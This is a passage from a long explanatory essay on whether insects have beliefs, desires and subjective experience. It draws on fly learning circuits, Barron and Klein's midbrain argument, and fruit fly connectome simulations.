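| No sugar, after learning | 1 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | −1 |

The fly's predicted value is the activity of the approach outputs minus that of the avoidance outputs, so it rises from 0 to 1. The prediction error is the difference between the two kinds of dopamine.

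This is a problem because a connection would need both kinds of dopamine to register the difference, and most experiments suggest that each connection receives only one. Bennett and colleagues therefore propose two modified models. One adds a constant strengthening of connections, which limits how large a value the fly can learn. The other adds connections between compartments of the mushroom body. Anatomists have found such connections in larvae, but their function is unknown. Bennett's team compared the models with 439 behavioural experiments from 14 earlier studies. The simulated effects of switching neurons on or off correlated with the real effects at 0.68 for one model and 0.65 for the other, so these experiments give little reason to prefer either.

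### When an expected shock does not come

An animal that has learned to fear a signal gradually stops fearing it if nothing bad follows. This is called extinction. *Integration of Parallel Opposing Memories Underlies Memory Extinction* (Felsenberg, Jacob and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which flies learned to avoid an odour paired with electric shocks. Half an hour later, the researchers presented the odour twice without a shock, and the flies then avoided it less. When the researchers blocked the reward dopamine neurons during these presentations, the flies went on avoiding the odour as before. Blocking the punishment dopamine neurons did not prevent extinction.

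A missing shock thus seems to work like a reward. Felsenberg and colleagues describe earlier work that found the reverse for food, where flies needed punishment dopamine neurons to learn that an odour no longer brought sugar. The last row of the table shows this pattern.

Felsenberg and colleagues also worked out how the odour could activate reward neurons when there was no reward:

1. The shock weakens the odour's effect on an output neuron for approach, MVP2.
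2. MVP2 normally inhibits output neurons for avoidance, including one called M6, so the odour now drives M6 more strongly.
3. M6 and a similar neuron excite some of the reward dopamine neurons.
4. If no shock follows, the dopamine weakens the odour's connections to M6, and the fly avoids the odour less.

After extinction, the researchers found both changes, though they recorded MVP2 and M6 in different flies. MVP2 still responded weakly to the odour, as it had after the shocks, and the odour now drove less input to M6. The flies had apparently kept the old memory and added an opposing one. A rule that stores a single value would keep only 0.44 after three rewards and one disappointment, and one weak reward could leave the same number. Flies store more than this, as those that went through extinction and then more shocks avoided the odour more strongly 90 minutes later than flies that had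 received only the original training.

Crickets also seem to keep separate memories of reward and disappointment. In *Spontaneous recovery from overexpectation in an insect*, crickets were given two cues together that each predicted a reward, but received only the amount that one cue usually brings. Because they had expected more, their preference for one of the cues weakened. A day later it had partly returned, which most theories of learning from errors do not predict. The study suggests that the disappointment created its own memory, which faded faster than the original one.

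### Whether flies compute the error

The extinction experiments show that dopamine neurons matter when an expectation fails, but not that their activity reflects how far the outcome differed from the expectation. Recordings have given mixed results. McCurdy, Sareen and colleagues (2021), in *Dopaminergic mechanism underlying reward-encoding of punishment omission during reversal learning in Drosophila*, identified a circuit that activates reward dopamine neurons when an odour stops bringing punishment. Felsenberg and colleagues expected a similar response in their own recordings, but the neurons' spontaneous activity fluctuated too much for them to tell whether it occurred.

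Dylla and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons while flies repeatedly smelled an odour and received a shock. The response declined over the trials, as it should if the shock was becoming less surprising. But it declined about as much when 90 seconds separated the odour from the shock, so Dylla and colleagues concluded that these neurons do not signal prediction errors. Bennett and colleagues reply that the flies might still have linked the two events across the gap, but accept that the evidence is insufficient either way.

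The clearest positive result comes from Choi, Srinivasan and Grover (2026), *Multi-timescale learning signals in Drosophila dopaminergic neurons*. They recorded flies trial by trial as the flies learned that a cue preceded something unpleasant. Activity in one type of dopamine neuron moved from the unpleasant event to the cue, fell when the event did not come, and rose when the event was stronger than expected. These changes closely resemble prediction error signals in monkeys. However, the neurons belong to a different cluster from those in the extinction experiments, and they also carried a slower signal that followed the progress of learning. The finding shows that a fly's brain can produce an error signal, but not that this signal changes the connections described above.

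Another kind of evidence comes from an effect called blocking. If a fly learns that smell X brings sugar, and then gets sugar after X and Y together, it should learn nothing about Y, because X already predicts the sugar and there is no prediction error. Most experiments on insects have found only partial blocking. Bennett and colleagues explain this by arguing that a mixture activates different Kenyon cells from X alone, so the fly only partly recognises X, is still somewhat surprised by the sugar, and learns about Y. Experiments on locusts support this explanation, because blocking was strong when the two cues came from different senses. The explanation also makes the theory harder to refute, since weak blocking no longer counts against it.

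Flies might also learn predictions without any error signal in their dopamine neurons. Zhao, Widmer and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive olfactory learning in Drosophila*, propose as one possibility that dopamine neurons represent the strength of the shock, and that learning adjusts the output neurons until their activity matches it. The comparison would then happen at the connection to the output neuron, so changes there would have to depend on how active that neuron is. Experiments cited by Bennett and colleagues suggest that they don't. Webb (2024), in *Beyond prediction error*, considers the actual learning rule an open question and doubts that reducing errors is the mushroom body's core function.

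A stricter test of the rule would measure the size of the error. With a = 0.5, a missing reward should produce an error of 0.5 after one rewarded trial and 0.875 after three. Researchers could give flies different numbers of rewarded trials, then leave out the sugar and check whether the dopamine response grows in this way.

### Hunger and the memory of food

A fly that has learned that an odour goes with sugar approaches it readily when hungry but not when full. Krashes, DasGupta and colleagues (2009), in *A neural circuit mechanism integrating motivational state with memory expression in Drosophila*, traced this to six dopamine neurons, or four by the count in *Neural basis of hunger-driven behaviour in Drosophila*. These neurons belong to the group that mostly signals punishment. In a fed fly they keep it from acting on its memory of the sugar, and in a hungry fly neuropeptide F inhibits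 them.

Krashes and colleagues could make flies show the memory or stop showing it without changing how much the flies had eaten. Fed flies showed it when the researchers blocked the dopamine neurons or stimulated the neurons that release neuropeptide F. Hungry flies stopped showing it when the researchers stimulated the dopamine neurons.

Eating does not erase what a fly has learned about an odour. In the dataset *Only hungry flies learn odor-sugar association*, hungry flies learned about an odour, had access to food, and then went hungry again before the test. They remembered normally two days after training. Flies that were full during training showed no memory, so hunger affects learning as well as later behaviour.

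This is the best evidence so far that an insect passes the test of separate wants. When the fly's need changes, its behaviour changes too, though it has learned nothing new about the odour. Huetteroth and colleagues also installed some memories in hungry flies that persisted after the flies had eaten, so a change from hungry to full does not suppress every memory. This weakens the objection that hunger was simply part of the situation in which the fly learned, and that the memory returns when the situation does.

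Hunger also affects some memories more than others. Feeding flies after training suppresses their memory of sugar but not their memory of water. Some of the memories that Huetteroth and colleagues installed disappeared after a meal, but one type was still there after seven days of unlimited food. The researchers suggest that some of the neurons that produced this type represent rewards other than food.

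Hunger can also influence memories that do not seem to concern food. Nunez, Sherer and colleagues (2025), in *Hunger Recruits a Parallel Circuit Encoding Alcohol Reward*, identified a single neuron that flies need to seek alcohol when they are hungry but not when they are fed. Hunger here looks more like a general drive, though alcohol also contains calories.

*Remembering Components of Food in Drosophila* describes experiments in which locusts and cockroaches learned to associate one colour or odour with food rich in carbohydrate and another with food rich in protein. Insects short of sugar later chose the carbohydrate cue, and insects short of protein chose the protein cue. A general increase in appetite would not explain these choices, because it would have made both cues more attractive.

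### A belief, a desire or both

The stored value of a smell resembles a belief in some ways. It depends on what has accompanied the smell in the past, it can be false, and new evidence corrects it. A fly that approaches a smell after the experimenter has stopped pairing it with sugar is acting on an outdated value.

But the value also resembles a desire, because the weaker connection to an avoidance neuron that records the smell's pairing with sugar makes the fly more likely to approach. This fits well with Millikan's idea of a signal that both informs and directs. Carruthers's newer account also allows for it, since he now thinks desires represent how good something is and can be incorrect.

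*Neural circuit mechanisms for transforming learned olfactory valences into wind-oriented movement* describes how memories of reward make flies walk upwind, towards the source of a smell. Certain neurons combine signals from output neurons for good and bad memories and can trigger a turn into the wind. The value is not tied to this movement, however, and could in principle feed into other actions.

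If a full fly keeps the stored value without acting on it, the value alone is not a desire for sugar. It is more natural to say that the value carries information and hunger determines whether the fly uses it. This is close to a belief-desire architecture, but that would also require the two states to combine according to their contents. Hunger might only let the fly act on whatever memories the food-related dopamine neurons have produced. The fly would then act as if it wanted sugar and expected to find it, without having any state that represents sugar as a goal.

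### What a smell is worth and what it leads to

A single value for each colour cannot explain how insects choose between foods. Suppose a locust has learned that blue goes with protein and green with carbohydrate, and both colours have a value of 0.875. If the locust is short of protein, it needs to know which colour goes with protein, and the two equal values do not contain this information.

The locust could store a separate value for each kind of nutrient and weight each value according to its needs. It would then know that blue is good when it is short of protein, without remembering anything else about the food. Or it could remember the particular food that blue leads to and work out how good that food is now. Dickinson's devaluation test was designed to detect the second kind of memory.

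Lemon-scented and mint-scented sugar have the same nutrients, so spoiling one of them after training would distinguish these possibilities. An insect that stores only a value for each nutrient should keep treating the two cues alike.

Fly larvae behave as if they remember outcomes. According to *Common microbehavioral “footprint” of two distinct classes of conditioned aversion*, larvae act on what they have learned about a reward only when the reward is absent, and on what they have learned about a punishment only when the punishment is present. This would make sense if a larva approached a smell in order to find sugar, since it doesn't need to search while it is on sugar. But a direct connection from the larva's taste neurons could also switch its learned responses on and off.

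Experiments on rats can test for knowledge that has nothing to do with value. Suppose a rat repeatedly hears a tone and then sees a light, without any reward. Later it learns that the light brings food. If it now looks for food when it hears the tone, it must have learned that the light followed the tone before either had any value to it. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine in rats responds to errors in predicting both rewards and neutral cues like these.

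The circuit described above has no obvious place for such a memory. It connects smells to output neurons that favour approach or avoidance, and *A big picture of a small brain* notes that so few output neurons are unlikely to represent in detail what the fly has sensed. An insect that passed the rats' test would need to store what follows what in some other way, perhaps in connections among the Kenyon cells or in another part of the brain.

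## The argument that insects have subjective experience

Knowing that a hungry bee remembers where nectar is and flies there doesn't tell us whether her hunger, or the taste of the nectar, feels like anything to her. In the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, an animal has subjective experience if there is something it is like to be that animal. Most people would say that bats have subjective experience and rocks don't.

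Whether insects have beliefs and whether they have subjective experience are separate questions. Carruthers credits bees with beliefs and desires but has denied that they are conscious, because on the theory he defended, an experience is conscious only if the creature can also have thoughts about it. One could also hold that insects feel warmth and hunger but have no beliefs, since a newborn baby presumably feels hungry before she has any beliefs about milk.

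### Barron and Klein's argument

The best-known case for insect experience comes from the biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein, who published it in 2016 in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness*. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In vertebrates, including people, structures in and around the midbrain model the moving body in its surroundings, and this is enough for a capacity for subjective experience.
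2. Structures in the insect brain do the same job.
3. So insects have a capacity for subjective experience.

The midbrain is a small region at the top of the brainstem, beneath the cortex, the folded outer layer that does much of human thinking. Klein and Barron (2016) give a longer version of the argument in *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*, where they separate the capacity for experience from its contents. Someone who goes blind, for example, loses the visual contents of experience but is still conscious. They claim only that insects have the bare capacity, not that insects are self-aware or reflect on their experience.

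Insects have no midbrain, so the argument works only if experience depends on what a brain structure does and not on the tissue it is made of. *Insect Consciousness* (Overgaard 2021) points out that theories of consciousness differ on this. Someone who thinks experience depends on particular kinds of nerve tissue could accept everything Barron and Klein say about people and still reject their conclusion about bees.

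### The evidence about the midbrain

Barron and Klein rely on the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker's 2007 account of how the midbrain might contribute to experience. When a person turns her head, the image of the room sweeps across her eyes even though the room is still. A moving animal must separate the changes it causes from changes in the world, and it is more efficient to do this once for all the senses than separately for each. In mammals, the superior colliculus, in the roof of the midbrain, combines sight, hearing and touch with information about the position of the eyes and body. Nearby structures track needs such as hunger, and others select among possible actions. Together they represent the world from the animal's position, weighted by what it needs, and Merker thinks this makes experience possible.

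Some of the evidence comes from people who lose and regain consciousness. Many general anaesthetics act mainly on structures below the cortex, and activity returns to those structures as patients emerge from anaesthesia or a coma. Damage to the cortex can change what people experience, but Klein and Barron know of no part of it whose loss reliably ends consciousness. Damage to the midbrain has much more severe effects.

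Merker also described children with hydranencephaly, who are born with fluid where most of the cortex should be. Some of them smile, laugh, turn towards things, learn, and recognise people. Rats whose cortex was removed soon after birth can still play, mate and rear young. But an animal could do all this without feeling anything, so the rats are weaker evidence of feeling than the children, whose expressions are more like those of people who can say what they feel.

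### Matching the two brains

The table sets out the parallels that Klein and Barron draw.

| Job | Vertebrates | Insects |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the moving body in space | Superior colliculus | Central complex |
| Tracking bodily needs | Hypothalamus and nearby nuclei | Small clusters of modulatory neurons |
| Using past experience | Several structures in the midbrain and basal ganglia | Mushroom bodies |
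| Choosing one action | Basal ganglia | Protocerebrum, a large region that connects the others |

Merker himself had excluded insects in 2007. He relied on a 1989 account, inspired by Brooks's layered robots, in which an insect's head mainly gathers information and clusters of nerve cells along its body decide what to do. Klein and Barron answer that small lesions near the central complex can leave an insect unable to start or direct its own movements, which should not happen if those clusters made the decisions. This seems a good reply, and the steering circuits of ants and flies support it.

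Others doubt that insects have enough neurons for subjective experience. Klein and Barron reply that numbers matter only if they affect how a brain is organised. The human nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system, is larger than a honeybee's whole brain, but a few widely branching neurons do a similar job in the bee.

The parallels are looser than the table suggests, because each row matches structures by a broad description of what they do. Two systems can both "choose one action" in very different ways. Nobody knows which features of the vertebrate system produce experience, so we can't tell whether the insect structures are similar enough to produce it too.

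### Does the midbrain suffice?

The philosopher Allen-Hermanson (2016), in *Is cortex unnecessary?*, disputes the premise about people and leaves the comparison with insects to others. He points out that a structure can support consciousness without being sufficient for it. Several of the studies that Barron and Klein cite also give the cortex a role. One team studying how people come round from anaesthesia concluded that "minimal cortical activity is necessary".

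In *Insect consciousness*, a response to 19 commentaries, Klein and Barron (2016) stress that the activity in that study was minimal. They say it was almost confined to one cortical area, the anterior cingulate, and that damage to this area on one side affects emotion more than consciousness. Damage on both sides can leave patients awake but neither moving nor speaking, and Klein and Barron think there is good evidence that these patients are still conscious. This weakens the case that consciousness requires the cortex, but the study doesn't show human experience without the cortex, because some cortical activity remained.

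The children with hydranencephaly come closest to showing that a person can be conscious without a working cortex. Brian Key, a neuroscientist, objects that most of them keep some cortex, and that the more responsive ones may have more of it in working order. Merker answers that surviving tissue may not work, and that good care greatly affects what the children can do and how long they live. Allen-Hermanson accepts that some of the children may well be conscious but doubts that informal observation can establish that a particular child has no working cortex. Merker himself called his account preliminary. Better brain recordings from the most responsive children could help settle whether they have any working cortex.

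Allen-Hermanson also raises blindsight, in which some people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field but guess what is there far more accurately than chance. Some of them report a vague awareness, and he cites evidence that this depends on surviving visual cortex. Klein and Barron reply that blindsight concerns the contents of experience, not the capacity for it. This answers the objection if a blindsighted person's other experiences show that the capacity is intact. But it makes their claim harder to test, since they can attribute almost any effect of cortical damage to a change in contents.

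They go further and say that their argument does not require that humans can be conscious without a cortex. Jon Mallatt and Todd Feinberg, who broadly support them, suggest that the cortex took over functions that structures below it once performed. If so, we can learn little about animals that never had a cortex by studying damage to a human one. But this would also remove much of the support for the first premise, which relied on people with brain damage to show what the midbrain can do alone.

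### What Key would look for instead

Key, Arlinghaus and Browman (2016), in *Insects cannot tell us anything about subjective experience*, question whether the midbrain is sufficient for subjective experience and whether it builds the combined representation that Barron and Klein describe. Key's own commentary, *Phenomenal consciousness in insects?* (2016), adds that no plausible theory places experience in the midbrain, and that the argument could equally be used to attribute experience to every animal with a central nervous system.

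Klein and Barron answer this last objection well. The roundworm *C. elegans* has a central nervous system, learns, and combines information from several senses, but it can't sense where objects are. A starving worm moves more and disperses at random, whereas a hungry ant or bee returns to where it found food before. Their argument therefore excludes the worm. It also excludes box jellyfish, which hunt with well-developed eyes but have no central control of their swimming.

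Key argues instead that a conscious brain must have networks that monitor its own sensory processing, and that it must condense detailed sensory information into summaries. He says that meeting these requirements is necessary for consciousness but would not prove that an insect is conscious. Klein and Barron reply that insects do summarise what they smell and see, and that their brains send signals back to the early sensory areas, which might count as monitoring. They doubt that this would satisfy Key, and they suspect that his monitoring networks amount to a second brain inside the brain, whose own awareness would then need explaining.

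*Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* applies a requirement of this kind to the fruit fly. It argues that experience depends on a brain predicting its own sensory processing, and that flies cannot feel pain because their brains lack the connections to do this for harmful stimuli. It also points out that maps from different senses converge in the spinal cord and in the midbrain of fish, and it treats both as lacking experience. The spinal cord is a fair counterexample to the idea that combining maps is enough for experience, though Barron and Klein also require the combined model to reflect needs and guide decisions. The fish midbrain is not a fair counterexample, because the two sides disagree about whether it produces experience.

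### Robots and zombies

Even if insect brains do everything Barron and Klein describe, they might do it without feeling anything. In *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, Birch (2022) summarises a common form of this objection, which is that we could build a robot that did the same things and we wouldn't think it was conscious. On this view insects are "natural zombies", Allen-Hermanson's phrase for animals that process information well and experience nothing. Allen-Hermanson adds that if insect brains resemble the vertebrate midbrain, and the midbrain works unconsciously, Barron and Klein have strengthened his case.

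The biologist Shelley Adamo objected that nobody doubts that bees simulate their surroundings, since they could not forage otherwise, and that the only surprising step is calling this consciousness. In *Reply to Adamo, Key et al., and Schilling and Cruse*, Klein and Barron deny that they define experience as a kind of information processing. This is fair, because they infer the link between the two from evidence about people, but their argument then depends on that evidence.

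Adamo also asked what a robot would gain from feeling pain. Klein and Barron answer that pain lets an animal weigh injury against other needs, whereas a reflex would make it withdraw. This explains why the weighing is useful, as it was for the bumblebees that accepted hot feeders for richer sugar, but not why it has to feel like anything, and a robot could be programmed to do it.

Malte Schilling and Holk Cruse objected, like Adamo, that Barron and Klein set the standard for experience too low. Few people would think that the navigation network Cruse built with Wehner had experiences. Klein and Barron answer such doubts by saying that nobody yet knows what a satisfying explanation of experience would look like, much as nobody before modern physiology could imagine how chemistry would explain life. They expect science to eventually show why function seems separable from feeling. This is a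 reason to keep looking, but it doesn't support the claim that the kind of processing the midbrain does is enough for experience.

Defenders of insect experience have a better reply to the demand that we assume insects have no experience until someone proves they do. Lloyd Morgan's rule is that we shouldn't explain behavior by a higher mental process when a lower one is enough. It doesn't support this demand, because experience may be one of the lower processes if it is ancient and widespread.

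### Where the argument stands now

Since 2016, opinion has moved towards accepting that insects are conscious. The Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness of 2012 recognised consciousness in mammals and birds and mentioned octopuses as a possibility. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness of 2024 said there is a realistic possibility of consciousness in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. This is a much weaker claim than saying that insects are probably conscious, and it rests on many behavioural signs taken together rather than on the midbrain argument.

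Individual behavioural signs are hard to interpret. Clint Perry and Barron gave honeybees sugar for a right choice and quinine for a wrong one, but let them leave a trial without choosing. The bees opted out more often on difficult trials, as if they knew when they were unsure. Klein and Barron point out that a bee might simply leave when neither option attracts her more. They don't think any behaviour on its own will show which animals have experiences, and Overgaard holds that no available method can. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* covers emotion, attention, prediction, sleep and the distinction between self and other, and also concludes that we can't be certain. One of its cases, described in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, is that male fruit flies deprived of mating seek out alcohol, though it shortens their lives.

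In *Phenomenal interface theory* (2025), Klein and Barron present a new version of their theory. They no longer try to derive from the human evidence that activity in certain structures is enough for consciousness. They openly assume this and ask what those structures do. They propose that the structures act as a "phenomenal interface", which converts what an animal senses, needs and remembers into a common form that can be used to estimate the value of each possible action. They doubt that this value can always be reduced to one number.

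Suppose, for example, that a colony needs both nectar and pollen. Trip A would bring 10 units of nectar and no pollen, trip B 10 of pollen and no nectar, and trip C 4 of each. If the colony can use only as much of one as it has of the other, C is best. But C never scores highest under a fixed weighting. If nectar has weight w and pollen 1 − w, A scores 10w, B scores 10(1 − w) and C scores 4, and either A or B always scores at least 5. To choose well, a forager would need to keep the two amounts separate until she decided. Klein and Barron think the roundworm's competing drives amount to fixed weights, so it could not solve such problems.

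Klein and Barron compare their assumption to that of the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, who mapped genes by assuming that chromosomes had something to do with inheritance, long before anyone knew how. Morgan could check his maps against the offspring of his flies, but nobody has a comparable way to check what a fly experiences. They offer the resemblance between the interface and experience as evidence, since both involve a point of view from which things matter. This gives the assumption some support, but a sceptic can accept that an insect has a point of view in this sense and still deny that it feels anything.

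The theory also leaves open what insects would feel. Klein and Barron observe that an insect in pain would have a stronger moral claim on people than one that only ever felt slightly sleepy. They suggest that people may have duties to honeybees as a group, such as not wiping them out with pesticides, even if it is hard to feel much sympathy for a single bee.

### Beliefs without feeling

The Conscious Entities blog post *Insect thoughts* (2016) argues that Barron and Klein are really describing what the philosopher Ned Block calls access consciousness, the availability of information for making decisions. If so, their work may bear more on belief than on feeling. Their second premise could be true even if nothing in an insect's brain produced experience.

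The case for beliefs would be stronger if bees had a single model that combined information about places with information about needs. A bee would then be unlikely to consist of modules that don't share information, which was the main obstacle to recombination. A change in need could also alter what the bee does with the same information, as the test of separate wants requires. Klein and Barron's contrast between the worm and the bee is nearly the detachment test, since only the bee heads for food she can't sense.

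Klein and Barron's model can be much simpler than this, though. They say that an animal may build it moment by moment, without storing anything, and that their view is compatible with Webb's doubts about representation in insects. A fly that kept correcting for its own movement and approached whatever currently smelled good could have such a model without any lasting information about where things are. It might then have experiences but no beliefs about anything out of reach. The interface also produces values for actions, and these blur the distinction between belief and desire, as the stored values of smells do in flies.

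So whether insects have beliefs depends on how their brains store and combine information, regardless of what they feel. Resolving the dispute about the midbrain would also settle whether a bee believes there is nectar to the north only on a view like Searle's, which ties belief to consciousness.

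## Complete wiring maps and whether they replace talk of beliefs

If insect beliefs depend on how a brain stores and combines information, it would help to know how the brain's neurons are connected. Biologists can now make a connectome of a fruit fly's brain, which is a map of its neurons and the synapses where they pass signals to one another. Some people expect such maps to make beliefs and desires unnecessary in explaining what an insect does.

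### How to map a brain

An electron microscope can show synapses, but only in very thin layers of tissue, so a team has to image a brain layer by layer and then follow each neuron through the stack. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) did this for an adult female fly in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, using images another team had published. Software traced the neurons, and people spent about 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. Other programs located the synapses and estimated which chemical each neuron releases. The chemical gives a good idea of whether the neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours.

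*The connectome of an insect brain* (Winding, Pedigo and colleagues, 2023) had already mapped the much smaller brain of a fly larva. Two later maps add the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* describes the first, from June 2026. The second, of a male fly, followed in September. According to Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, the team that made the second map cut the nervous system into 66 pieces, then repeatedly scanned the surface of each piece and shaved off a thin layer. The scanning kept seven microscopes running for a year.

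| Map | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Larva's brain (2023) | 3,016 | 548,000 |
| Adult female's brain (2024) | 139,255 | 54.5 million |
| Adult's brain and nerve cord (June 2026) | About 160,000 | Not given in press reports |
| Adult male's brain and nerve cord (September 2026) | 166,700 | 124 million |

The maps contain nearly every neuron but not every connection. In the 2024 brain map, software detected about 130 million synapses, but the team could link only 45 per cent of the receiving ends to a neuron, because many of the thinnest twigs remain unattached. Dorkenwald and colleagues usually count two neurons as connected only if they share at least five synapses, to guard against software errors. Their map also leaves out electrical synapses and doesn't record how strong each synapse is.

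### A simulated brain that tastes sugar

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the 2024 map into a simulation. Each simulated neuron has a voltage that rises when neighbours excite the neuron, falls when they inhibit it, and otherwise leaks back to a resting level. If the voltage climbs seven millivolts above rest, the neuron fires.

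The researchers took the model's connections and synapse counts from the map, and used the chemical estimates to set which connections excite and which inhibit. They took the neurons' electrical properties from earlier work and used the same values for every neuron. They did not train the model, and its only free parameter was the effect of a single synapse. With the value they used, one signal would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire. Most connections have fewer than ten synapses, so a simulated neuron usually needs many signals close together in time to fire.

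When the researchers activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube) fired every time. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100 simulations. They then used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in living flies. Ten of the 11 types that the model had predicted would extend the proboscis did so, as did four of the 95 that it had predicted would not.

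These numbers make the model look slightly better than it is, because most neurons have no effect on the proboscis. Someone who predicted that none of the types would affect it would have been right about 92 of them, while the model was right about 101. The researchers tested 164 predictions in all, and 91 per cent were correct, or 84 per cent excluding this experiment.

The surprising predictions are better evidence. Researchers had thought that one group of taste neurons attracts flies to weak salt. The model correctly predicted that these neurons discourage feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. In the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same cell, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate this cell strongly, and recordings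 from flies showed the same.

The model's failures come from what it leaves out. Simulated neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a resting neuron changes nothing. This probably explains why the model missed the effect of a neuron called Phantom, which seems to work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. The model also leaves out hunger, learning, and neuropeptides, which are chemical signals that can act far from where a neuron releases them.

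### A simulated eye that detects movement

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) simulated the fly's visual system with its wiring fixed in advance. They pieced together the connections between 64 cell types from partial reconstructions and assumed that the same pattern repeats across the eye. The resulting network had 45,669 neurons and 734 unknown parameters, such as how quickly each cell type responds and how strongly one type affects another. The researchers used deep learning to adjust these parameters until the network could estimate the motion in video sequences.

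The training used no recordings from flies, yet the models' results agreed with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Biologists already knew whether 32 of the cell types prefer light or dark, and the models together got all 32 right. Models with the real wiring but random values for the other parameters also predicted light and dark preferences well, but did poorly on the direction of movement.

The researchers trained 50 versions of the model, which did not all work the same way. In real flies, T4c cells respond to upward movement. In some versions these cells preferred upward movement, in others they preferred downward movement, and in a third group they had no preference. The groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the wrong versions performed almost as well as the right ones. Lappalainen and colleagues say that neither a circuit's wiring nor its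 task is enough on its own to determine how it works. Here, even the two together left several possibilities, though a recording from one cell type could rule out most of the wrong ones.

Neither simulation controls a body. Lappalainen and colleagues think that detailed mechanical models of the fly make it possible to contemplate joining the two.

*Linking structure and function* (2025) argues that fly connectomes already show we can predict function from structure. This is fair for taste, grooming and vision, where biologists know the inputs and the expected outputs. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) uses wiring alone to predict that certain cells respond to the orientation of shapes, and leaves the prediction for experiments to test. It is harder to predict what a circuit does with a memory, because nobody knows in advance what the memory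 should contain.

### Whether beliefs would become redundant

The philosopher Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a theory, and that neuroscience might show it to be false. Chemists had similarly abandoned phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. A milder view is that beliefs would have nothing left to explain if biologists knew every step between a smell and a movement, because the neurons would already explain the movement.

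The milder view rules out too much. Molecules explain what neurons do, so the same reasoning would make neurons unnecessary in explanations too, and it would rule out beliefs in people as well as in flies.

In 1991 Dennett replied more positively that a pattern can be real even if someone who tracked every detail would not need it. His example was the Game of Life, a simulation in which squares on a grid turn on and off according to the state of their neighbours. Some groups of squares, called gliders, travel diagonally across the grid. Following a glider is a much quicker way to make predictions than calculating every square, and the predictions hold whatever kind of computer runs the game.

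The neuroscientist David Marr made a related point in 1982. He distinguished between what a system computes and why, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry it out. A cash register adds up prices whether it uses cogs or chips. The 50 versions of the fly's eye show why this distinction is useful, since the researchers knew the parts and the task but still had several procedures to choose from.

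These arguments show that a complete wiring map would not make every higher-level description redundant, but they don't establish that the right description of an insect includes beliefs. A thermostat also has a task, a procedure and parts. For a fly, the most useful description above the level of neurons might include only the stored value of a smell and an appetite.

### A hungry fly and a remembered smell

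The two kinds of explanation can be compared using a fly that approaches a sugar-linked smell only when it is hungry. In the circuit explanation, training weakened the connections from the neurons that respond to the smell to the neurons that drive avoidance, and hunger, acting through neuropeptide F, inhibits the few dopamine neurons that stop a full fly from acting on this memory.

The belief-desire explanation is that the fly believes the smell leads to sugar, and that it wants sugar only when it is hungry.

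| Change | Circuit explanation predicts | Belief-desire explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Starve the full fly again | It approaches | It approaches |
| Block those few dopamine neurons in a full fly | It approaches | Nothing, unless we know that this makes the fly want sugar |
| Train another fly with different wiring | It approaches, if learning follows the same rule | It approaches |
| Spoil that kind of sugar after training, away from the smell | It still approaches, if the fly stores only a value | It stops approaching |

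A connectome alone could not predict the first result. A fly could have the same connectome before and after a meal, even though its neurons release a different amount of neuropeptide F and other neurons respond differently. The circuit explanation therefore relies on much more than a wiring map. With that extra knowledge, it does better in the second row, where experiments have confirmed its prediction.

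The third row favours beliefs less than it seems to. Dorkenwald and colleagues report that the mushroom body's main neurons vary a great deal between individual flies, and that some of their connections look nearly random, so a list of the synapses that changed in one fly would be useless for predicting another. But a circuit explanation can refer instead to whichever neurons the smell activates, and it then covers every fly. The belief-desire explanation has a clearer advantage when we compare a fly with an animal whose brain is organised differently.

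The two explanations in the last row predict different behavior, so they can't both correctly describe the same process. If the fly stopped approaching at once, biologists would need to look for connections that record which food the smell goes with. If it kept approaching even after tasting the spoiled sugar again, "the fly believes the smell leads to sugar" would be a poor description, however convenient. The general argument about levels of explanation can't show which of these would happen.

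### What wiring could count against beliefs

A map would count against beliefs if it showed that insects' different behaviours don't draw on a shared store of information. Suppose a bee's brain contained one memory that reached only the neurons for flying out to a flower patch, and another, unconnected to the first, that reached only the neurons for flying home. Saying that she believes the patch is north of the hive would then wrongly suggest that correcting her outward course would also correct her way home.

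Finding that hunger and thirst only change how strongly an insect's senses respond would also count against desires. This is mostly how they affect taste in flies. Shiu and colleagues report that hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons, and that thirst tunes the neurons that sense water. The two pathways then largely merge. In their model, 377 neurons respond to sugar and 391 to water, and 250 of these respond to both. *Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit* finds that the route from taste to movement takes only three or four synapses. A hungry fly in effect gets a stronger signal from sugar and extends its proboscis, and nothing in this circuit needs to represent sugar as a goal. If hunger always worked like this, flies would have drives but no desires. The remembered smell is different because hunger affects whether the fly uses the memory.

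The existing maps give mixed evidence about a shared store. Winding and colleagues looked for neurons in the larva that both receive from and send to many others. Of 26 pairs of such neurons, 19 connect directly to the output neurons of the learning centre or to the neurons that teach it. Some of these neurons combine learned values with inborn ones, and at least one can push the larva either towards a smell or away from it. This is good evidence that larvae combine values before acting, but weaker evidence of a store of facts, because a value can be shared without any record of what has that value.

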